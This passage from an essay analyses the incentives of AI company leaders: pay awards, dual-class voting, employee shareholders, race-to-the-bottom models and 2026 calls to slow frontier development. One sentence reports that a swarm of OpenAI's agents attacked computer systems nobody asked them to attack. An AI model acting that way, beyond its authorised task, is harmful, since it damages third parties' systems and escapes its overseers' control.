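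Each founder owns roughly 1.6% of the company, so a wasted dollar costs each of them 1.6 cents. A founder with the private gain of 0.04 per unit from the earlier example would choose a scale of 10 + 0.04/0.016 = 12.5, whereas shareholders would choose 10. A founder with Zuckerberg's larger stake and the same private gain would choose 10.3.

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. A founder who cared only about the money he kept would then lose about a third of a cent for each dollar the company wasted, so he would have even less reason to avoid waste. One who cared just as much about the money he gave away would have the same incentives as before. A pledge may show that a founder doesn't want to be personally rich, but it doesn't remove the motive to grow. A founder who thinks his causes urgently need billions of dollars could want growth more than one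 who wants the money for himself.

Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which develops AI through SpaceXAI. SpaceX paid him $54,080 in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). It has also promised him shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Those shares carry extra votes, so they would give him more control of the company as well as more money.

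Sam Altman is the hardest to assess. He turned down shares in OpenAI when it was setting up its ownership structure, and NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts his salary at about $76,000. His wealth comes mostly from other companies, including the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion. His co-founder Greg Brockman, who advised him to take shares, has a stake that was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman now regrets turning down the shares and has called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

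A leader with no shares doesn't profit when the company's value rises, but he also doesn't lose money when it falls. If *a* is zero in the earlier example, any private gain from scale, however small, makes the leader want to expand without limit. In reality Altman could lose his job or his reputation, so there is some limit, but it doesn't come from ownership. Having no shares also makes it easier for him to be cautious, because stopping at the scale that safety stakeholders prefer would cost shareholders money but not him.

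Altman's outside holdings are the largest gap in what the public knows. If Helion sold electricity to OpenAI, for instance, he could gain from a data centre that lost money for OpenAI's shareholders. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected this to bring closer scrutiny of such conflicts. But OpenAI does not plan to list in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026), and it can keep the filing private until it is nearly ready to sell shares. Until the filing is public, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has promised him shares or what business it does with companies he part-owns.

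Filings also leave out status. The leader of the company that builds the most capable AI gets attention from presidents and a likely place in history. Both probably depend more on the company's scale than on its profit. Status has no price, but an overseer can learn something about its value to leaders from what they ask for when they bargain. Verdict reports that Musk, while negotiating his 2025 award, indicated that he might leave Tesla unless he got guarantees about his voting interest as well as payment for past work.

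### What Tesla's 2025 award pays Musk for

The award could give Musk up to 423.7 million shares, or about 12% of Tesla, in 12 instalments. Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, explains that he earns each instalment when Tesla has reached the next of 12 market values and met enough of 12 operating targets. The first requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one target, the second requires the next market value and any two targets, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all 12 targets. Research & Development World reports that the shares he earns will vest only after 7.5 to 10 years.

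Eight of the operating targets are for adjusted EBITDA, ranging from $50 billion to $400 billion. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with some further adjustments. Depreciation is how accounts spread the cost of equipment over its life. Because EBITDA leaves it out, EBITDA can rise even when an investment loses money. If Tesla spent $100 billion on computing equipment that lasted five years and added $15 billion a year to EBITDA, shareholders would get back only $75 billion of their $100 billion.

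| Condition | Target | What it rewards | How Tesla could meet it at shareholders' expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $2 trillion, rising to $8.5 trillion | Size, as investors price it | Sell new shares and spend the money on acquisitions |
| Cars | 20 million in total | Size | Sell cars at a loss |
| Self-driving subscriptions | 10 million | Size | Discount them heavily |
| Humanoid robots | 1 million delivered | Size | Sell robots at a loss |
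| Robotaxis | 1 million in operation | Size | Run more taxis than passengers will pay for |
| Adjusted EBITDA | Eight targets, up to $400 billion | Profit before the cost of equipment | Buy equipment that never earns back its price |

Some targets are also much closer than others. Tesla had already produced 8 million cars when it proposed the award, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Proposes $1 Trillion Compensation Plan for Elon Musk* (2025), but the highest EBITDA target is 28 times the highest in Musk's previous award, from 2018. Musk could earn the first four instalments, a third of the total, by meeting the four product targets and no EBITDA target, as long as Tesla's market value reached $3.5 trillion. Every later instalment requires at least one EBITDA target, and the last requires all eight.

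The market-value targets in Musk's Tesla award are shareholders' best protection. If investors can see that Tesla is losing money on every robot, its share price should fall and Musk should miss the next target. This protection fails if investors are as overconfident as the leader. Such awards also need a clause that raises the market-value targets after large share sales or acquisitions, because otherwise a company can increase its market value without making existing shareholders any richer. None of the award's twelve operating targets concerns safety.

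Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 1.89 billion votes for and 565 million against, with 12 million abstentions, so 77% of the votes cast for or against were in favour. Musk's own shares didn't decide the result, because the winning margin was 1.33 billion votes, more than a third of all Tesla's shares and far more than he owned.

This is unusually strong evidence that outside shareholders endorsed paying a leader to expand. But they were voting under the threat that they might lose Musk if they rejected the award, and Tesla's board told them that it "could not risk losing the best leader in the industry". Some may have voted for the award while wishing it were smaller or had different conditions. Shareholders who approve an incentive to grow also don't necessarily approve everything the leader does to earn it. Molla noted in *Tesla shareholders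 support Musk much more than Musk's xAI* that the same shareholders were much less enthusiastic about investing in Musk's AI company.

Very large pay awards did not reliably lead to strong share-price performance in a study that the Stanford professor David Larcker describes in Analysis Group's *Corporate Control, Executive Incentives, And Board Oversight* (2026). The study covered 40 awards to 28 chief executives, each award with an expected value above $100 million. A few executives received enormous payouts, but many received less than the expected value and some received nothing. Larcker would judge an award by the board's reasons, the difficulty of the targets and the independence of the approval, rather than by its size alone.

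Musk's award also gives him more power as Tesla grows. Under an agreement filed with the results, Tesla's corporate secretary holds the votes of shares that Musk hasn't yet earned, so each instalment he earns can add about 1% of Tesla's shares to his voting power. The award starts out under shareholders' control but could therefore make it harder for them to restrain him later.

### The ownership wedge and what it does

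Zuckerberg already has more votes than all other Meta shareholders combined. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, whereas ordinary Class A shares carry one. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758,006,749 Class A and 342,307,492 Class B shares were present at its May 2026 meeting, directly or by proxy, and that they held 92.19% of all votes. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* says he owns nearly all the Class B shares. If every Class B share was present and belonged to him, his ownership wedge follows in four steps:

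1. The votes present were 1,758.0 million + 10 × 342.3 million = 5,181.1 million. Dividing by 0.9219 gives 5,620.0 million votes in total.
2. His 3,423.1 million votes were 60.9% of that total.
3. The remaining 2,196.9 million votes belonged to the same number of Class A shares, so Meta had 2,539.2 million shares altogether. His 342.3 million were 13.5% of them.
4. The wedge was therefore 60.9 − 13.5 = 47.4 percentage points.

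NorthStar Asset Management (2026), a shareholder that wants Meta to adopt one vote per share, gives similar figures of 61% of the votes and 14% of the shares. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, so Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his holding and still have a majority of the votes. He needs only 9.1% of all shares to keep that majority.

The wedge can mislead an overseer who ignores the size of the stake. A founder with 50% of the votes and 2.6% of the value would have the same wedge as Zuckerberg but would bear only a fifth as much of any loss.

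*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) studied American dual-class companies, where insiders typically hold a larger share of the votes than of the equity. Where this gap was wider, chief executives received higher pay and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. The paper also estimated, from companies' market values, that an extra dollar of cash or capital expenditure was worth less to outside shareholders where the gap was wider, as one would expect if investors thought the insiders would spend money badly.

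These results fit empire building better than the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, because the managers best protected from shareholders spent money badly instead of avoiding decisions. The study justifies looking more critically at capital expenditure when the wedge between votes and ownership is as wide as Meta's. It doesn't show that giving a particular founder more votes would make him waste more, because companies choose their own voting structures, and founders who intend to take large private gains may also insist on the widest wedge.

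Defenders of founder control argue that outside investors are too impatient. Meta's board says this control structure lets it and the management focus on the long term. In 2025 the company spent $21 billion, about 18% of its total costs, on Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division. Ordinary shareholders might well have cut the division by now. Whether keeping it is patience or overreach depends on whether its products eventually make money.

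Meta's returns can support either side of the argument over founder control, depending on the starting date. An investment of $100 at the end of 2020 had grown to $243 by the end of 2025, while the same amount in the peer group used in the proxy statement had grown to $445. But an investment made at the end of 2022, after Meta's shares had fallen sharply, had grown to 5.5 times its original value, compared with 4.8 times for the peer group. One company's returns over a few years can't show whether its founder should have had less control.

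Investor pressure could also make a developer less careful. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports Altman's argument that going public during a major change in what models can do might push OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. Dina's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a listed OpenAI's share price dropped for the sake of the mission, "then it falls". But OpenAI is still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can also press for growth.

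A leader protected from investors can do what he already wanted to do, whether that is more cautious or more reckless than shareholders would like. Safety stakeholders should therefore welcome founder control only if they have good reason to think the founder is more cautious than the shareholders. The best evidence would be that he had given up revenue or a lead over rivals when nobody could have forced him to, and promises to do so would be much weaker evidence.

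### Employees and partners who profit from growth

Many people besides the leader gain from a developer's growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from the wrong people. It builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies gradually abandon their social aims. In their theory, shareholders with tiny stakes don't feel responsible for the outcome of a takeover, so they sell to a bidder who promises higher profits from harmful activity. Boards adopt the harmful activity themselves to keep such bidders away.

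OpenAI and Anthropic therefore limited shareholders' power over their boards. But as start-ups they had too little cash for the scarce researchers and enormous computing power they needed, so they paid partly with claims on future profits. The chapter calls employees and suppliers with such claims "superstakeholders", because they want growth as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company, employees by leaving and suppliers by cutting off its servers.

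Ordinary employees often prefer a stable company, since they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails. The chapter argues that AI researchers have less to fear because they can easily find other work, and that they have a lot to gain if the company's value multiplies. Between two sales of employees' shares, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a large investor and supplier, and the company soon reinstated him.

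That episode fits the argument, but loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board behaved could also explain it. The chapter describes its account of what happened as speculation. A good test of the argument would be to look at cases where employees' financial interests conflict with their other loyalties.

Selling some shares should give employees less reason to push for growth, but a rise in the value of the shares they keep can outweigh that effect. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of staff who had been there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. A year later its valuation was $965 billion, so even staff who sold the full 20% probably had far more at stake than before the sale.

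Some employees put safety before money, which suggests that shares do not make everyone support growth. The Indian Express mentions two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 because they thought there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. But when worried employees leave, those who remain may be more comfortable with expansion on average, so resignations like these could make the problem worse.

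Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing is better evidence against the argument, because employees and investors would presumably welcome an easy way to sell their shares. But the delay does them limited harm as long as the company keeps arranging private sales at high valuations.

The argument is strongest for partners that also supply computing power. Amazon, for example, owns over 5% of Anthropic and sells it computing power. Suppose Anthropic buys $1 billion of computing power from Amazon that it doesn't need. Amazon loses about $50 million as a 5% owner, but gains $200 million if its profit margin on the sale is 20%. Whenever Amazon's profit margin is higher than its percentage stake, it gains from such purchases while the other shareholders lose. Financial Express reports that the Anthropic shares held mainly by strategic partners normally carry no votes, but a supplier's influence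 comes largely from the chips it supplies.

Leaders who expand too far may therefore be responding to employees and partners rather than pursuing their own interests. OpenAI grew enormously under Altman, who had no shares in it, while many of the people he depended on had a great deal to gain. His own love of the mission or of prominence would explain this just as well. Even leaders who are only giving employees and partners what they want can expand further than shareholders or safety stakeholders would endorse, because shareholders lose from the waste and safety stakeholders bear the risk. Leaders also have a say in whether a company pays its staff in shares and which suppliers can invest, so they may have created some of the pressure on themselves.

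If employees are driving the expansion, cutting the leader's pay will do little to slow it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving staff more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it has accidents. Someone independent would have to measure the results, because a board that had already drifted from the company's social aims could set easy goals. Such awards usually run for about three years, but a researcher's work could contribute to a disaster long after that. The chapter also considers bonds that a company need not repay if it keeps to its social aims, which would let it pay staff and suppliers in cash. Few investors may want these bonds, and they would certainly not buy enough to match what frontier developers now spend.

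## Ruling out competition as the explanation

Leaders of AI developers often say that they expand because their rivals would otherwise overtake them, and they may well be right. Even without greed or overconfidence, competition can push every developer to a scale that none of their leaders prefers. Before blaming a decision on a leader's motives, an overseer has to ask whether an unselfish leader in the same position would have decided differently.

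### How a race makes everyone less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under four assumptions:

- Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
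- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but they matter less when µ is large, because skill then decides more of the race.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

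Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others pick. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, and so

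*s* = µ/(*en*).

Teams choose total safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If all five chose total safety, each would have the same chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.2. Every team would prefer that outcome, but no team can bring it about alone.

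The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. With the same µ and *e*, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 will choose a safety level of 0.3. AI developers publish test scores and release new models every few months, so they are probably closest to the public case in the bottom row. Armstrong and colleagues considered secrecy as a remedy but pointed out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each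 other enough to agree on a limit.

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the five-team race where nobody knows anything from 60% to 20%. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding safely, not how much it fears that the rival will be careless. Shareholders may mind a great deal, since a rival's success could make their shares worthless, whereas most of the public probably cares much less which company wins. A leader who minds even more than his shareholders do will take risks that they wouldn't, and he could still truthfully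 say that he was responding to competition.

The model assumes one race with one winner, while real developers release AI systems repeatedly and can share a market. It also assumes that safety work never helps a team win, although many customers will pay more for a system they can rely on. These simplifications make the model better at explaining why careful people might race than at estimating the risk.

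### The mutual-limit test

A simpler example applies the same reasoning to scale. Two developers each choose whether to expand slowly or fast, and each leader wants only what is best for his shareholders. The first two rows of the table show what each outcome is worth to a leader. The third row adds a private benefit of 1.5, such as status, that a leader gets from expanding fast.

| Leader's choice | If the rival is slow | If the rival is fast |
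|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |
| Fast, with a private benefit of 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Without the private benefit, each developer still does better by expanding fast, getting 4 instead of 3 if its rival goes slowly and 2 instead of 1 if its rival expands fast. Both therefore expand fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to slow down wouldn't solve it, since each leader would gain by breaking the promise, but both leaders would accept a binding limit that held them to the slow pace.

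A leader with the private benefit gets 3.5 from the race and 3 from the limit, so he rejects the limit even though it would make his shareholders better off. An overseer can therefore learn something about a leader's motives from whether he would accept a limit that also bound his rivals and that outsiders could verify.

The test misses small private benefits. A leader whose private benefit is 0.5 gets 2.5 from the race, so he accepts the limit. In this example, a leader refuses only if his private benefit is above 1. A leader who is ahead may also accept because the limit would keep his rivals behind him.

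Leaders sometimes refuse a limit for innocent reasons. A leader may doubt that inspectors would catch a cheat, worry about a third developer that the limit doesn't cover, or be overconfident that he will win. Asking what would change his mind can help test the reason he gives. If he objects to weak inspections and then rejects strong ones too, the inspections were probably not his real reason.

Publicly endorsing a limit is much weaker evidence than accepting one. The leader with the private benefit of 1.5 loses 0.5 if the limit takes effect. If he thinks there is only a 2% chance of that, his expected loss from endorsing it is 0.01, and he could easily gain more than that from the good publicity. A public endorsement is better evidence when the limit has a real chance of being adopted, or when the leader gives something up to make its adoption more likely.

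### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Some went further in their own comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

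The letter is good evidence that many employees believe competition is driving the pace. They know the companies well, and many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But employees can't see their leaders' motives directly, and it is easier for them to blame competition than their employer.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

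Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the pace would come from agreements, first among developers in democratic countries and later among governments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wanted governments to grant limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He also suggested checkpoints at which a model that reached a certain capability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

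Leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their replies differed in how much they offered:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. He added the next day that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work on safety, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports.
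- Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He also shared an interview from July in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had already proposed an industry standards body that would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

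Musk's three-word reply did not commit his company to anything. Altman's is stronger evidence, because he promised something outsiders can check and gave up a convenient legal reason for doing nothing. But he was talking about safety standards, and a developer could meet high standards while growing as fast as before.

None of the four had much to lose by agreeing. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Without his support, a binding limit on American developers was unlikely. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some people read the essay as marketing for the sale (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

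Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own, and that any measure other than admitting evaluators would require the whole industry to act together. In his reading, the prospectus also presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

The prospectus is consistent with Amodei having meant what he wrote in September. Even a leader with no private benefit would refuse to slow down alone, because he would get 1 instead of 2. Without contradicting himself, he could tell investors that he has to automate AI research to survive and ask governments to restrain everyone who does it.

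### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law for frontier developers and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, would follow.

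Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up almost half its lead. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A leader who cared only about winning would not volunteer for this delay, so it is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than either essay. It also suggests that Anthropic had at least six weeks to spare despite competition, which makes competition a weaker excuse for any earlier decision that the company rushed by less than six weeks.

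There are two reasons not to make too much of the delay. Outsiders can't easily check that training would otherwise have begun in November. Investors also don't seem to have thought the delay would cost the company much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They may have liked a law that would also restrain Anthropic's rivals, or they may have expected the delay to make little difference.

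Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought the offer absurdly small.

Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before AI becomes dangerously capable. Amodei thought a delay of a year or more would greatly reduce the risk. Waiting 14 days after each generation would add at most 84 days, less than a quarter of a year. The legal version would add 360 to 540 days, which is about as long as Amodei had in mind. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

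One would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days from a leader who fears his rivals and would accept a mutual limit, but also from one who wants credit for a proposal he doesn't think will pass. Diario TI notes that Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

As far as is publicly known, none of these leaders has had to accept or refuse a specific limit. A board or an investor could propose one without waiting for Congress, by asking a leader to sign a commitment that takes effect once named rivals sign it too. Signing would put the leader at little disadvantage if the rivals held back, so a leader who really wanted a limit would have no good reason to refuse if competition law allowed it.

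*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four arrangements that a leader could be asked about: a voluntary pause under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose tests can trigger a pause for everyone, and a legal duty to test models and stop if they prove dangerous. A leader who supports only the voluntary pause hasn't accepted a binding limit.

The level of the limit matters too, because anyone can accept a limit too loose to affect them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule requiring each company to create less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%.

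### When the race is a poor excuse

A leader can justify almost any decision by saying that the company has to win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that people who talk about leading in AI rarely say which capabilities they mean, how large a lead they need or how long it must last. A leader who cites competition should be able to name the rival, estimate how many months the company would lose by delaying, and explain why this particular decision would help. Competition might explain an early order for chips, but it doesn't explain why the company paid too much for them or bought them from a business that the leader partly owns. A leader who says that the company can delay a risky model on its own also can't claim that its rivals leave it no choice.

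Leaders also help create the race that they say forces them to expand. Amodei says that being ahead makes it easier to move other companies towards safer practices, but admits that it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the trade-off is worth it because competitors copy practices that help Anthropic recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads others to race too, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that its example would still have some effect from second place, so he needs another argument for being first.

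Contracts can also commit a company to the race. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that this money is a bet on speed. Suppose such contracts cost a slow developer 1.5, because it must pay for chips that it can't use profitably. In the two-developer example, the mutual limit is then worth only 1.5 to shareholders, while the race is still worth 2, so even a leader with no private benefit would reject the limit on their behalf. An overseer who applied the test at this point would learn little about the leader's motives. The overseer would do better to ask why he signed the contracts, and whether he considered then that they would make it harder to slow down.

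Even when competition drove a decision, safety stakeholders may not have endorsed it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts ranked competitive dynamics among the most severe, and on average gave them a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that many safety stakeholders think leaders should help end the race.

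The best defence of a leader who keeps racing is that stopping alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason when it weakened its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The defence depends on the rival being less careful, and every leader has an interest in believing that it is. If the rival is just as careful, losing the lead hurts the company's shareholders but does little harm to the public. An overseer should ask for evidence about the rival's safeguards, such as its incident record or the findings of outside testers.

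Slowing down may shrink American developers' lead over China by less than their leaders suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers held back their models for another six months, Chinese developers would also get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

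These estimates are uncertain, and they assume that American developers slow down together. A developer that stops alone has more to fear from its American rivals, which are closer behind. But the leaders of those rivals said in September that they wanted to slow down.

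## Testing spending on computing power against shareholders' wishes

A leader who races for good reasons is still betting shareholders' money. An overseer can use the company's accounts and the stock market to judge whether they would approve. This takes four steps:

1. Compare capital expenditure (capex) with operating cash flow, the cash that the business brings in before any investment.
2. Find out how the company pays for capex that its cash flow doesn't cover.
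3. Estimate how much extra revenue the equipment has to earn, and judge whether that is plausible.
4. Look at what investors say about the spending and what they do with their money.

### Capex and cash flow

Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon and Meta now spend more on capex than their businesses bring in, while Microsoft still spends less. The table gives their latest figures in billions of dollars.

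| Company | Period to 30 September 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as a share of cash flow | Free cash flow | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Three months | 42.3 | 51.4 | 122% | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | Twelve months | 168.3 | 210.7 | 125% | −42.4 | 220 |
| Meta | Three months | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Three months | 58.0 | 45.2 | 78% | 18.6 | 175 |

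Meta (2026) and Amazon (2026) published their cash flows with their third-quarter results, and Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) gives Amazon's plan for the year. Alphabet's figures come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Microsoft's operating cash flow comes from ITHome's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%* (2026), and its other figures come from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

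Just a year earlier, Alphabet had quarterly free cash flow of $24.6 billion, and Amazon had $14.8 billion over twelve months. One-off payments explain only part of the decline. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the more recent quarter, but its capex would have exceeded its cash flow by $3.9 billion even without the fine.

Leases make the companies hard to compare. A finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, gives a company a data centre at once and spreads the payments over many years. Microsoft's capex of $45.2 billion includes such leases, but its free cash flow subtracts only the $39.4 billion it paid in cash. Subtracting the full $45.2 billion would reduce free cash flow from $18.6 billion to $12.8 billion. Meta's capex includes this quarter's repayments on older finance leases, so a large new lease would barely show until the payments began. An overseer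 should therefore ask for the total value of the leases signed during the period.

A company with negative free cash flow is relying on savings or outside money, though it is not necessarily wasting money. How much this reliance restrains the company's leader depends on where the money comes from.

### Whether debt restrains the spending

Alphabet raised about four and a half times the gap between its capital spending and its cash flow during the quarter, borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. It ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Jensen recommended paying such money out to shareholders, but Alphabet kept it, so its managers have more to spend.

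Amazon has also borrowed heavily. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* puts its net debt, including leases, at $157.7 billion. Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) reports that its quarterly interest bill rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion in a year. But the interest equalled only about 6% of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating profit in the same quarter, which is too little to force its managers to give anything up.

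Meta has $82.5 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a gap like last quarter's for almost ten years. It nevertheless plans to create a class of nonvoting shares in January 2027, partly to raise capital for AI. Investors can refuse to buy these shares at a bad price, but they will have no say after buying them. Meta reports that a committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan and that shareholders approved it by written consent. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes and could probably have given that consent alone, so the approval is weak evidence of what the other shareholders wanted.

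Microsoft has been the most restrained. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said it could borrow but hadn't needed to, and it plans to keep free cash flow positive throughout its financial year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. It also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter, which an empire builder would be reluctant to do.

The software company Oracle may be the best example of lenders restraining a leader. In October it promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI by the end of its 2030 financial year, and it expects its capital spending to peak this financial year and next. CNA reports that the cost of insuring debt against default had risen for many companies involved in AI. If this is why Oracle made the promise, creditors restrained it, though by making new loans expensive rather than by using up its cash. But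 Oracle may simply have finished planning what it wanted to build.

Debt has so far mostly paid for more growth at the four larger companies. It will start to restrain them if interest takes a much larger share of their profits or lenders refuse to lend them more.

### Commitments that don't look like debt

AI developers that rent computing power have little capital expenditure, so comparing it with cash flow misses most of their spending. An overseer has to add up their rental contracts instead.

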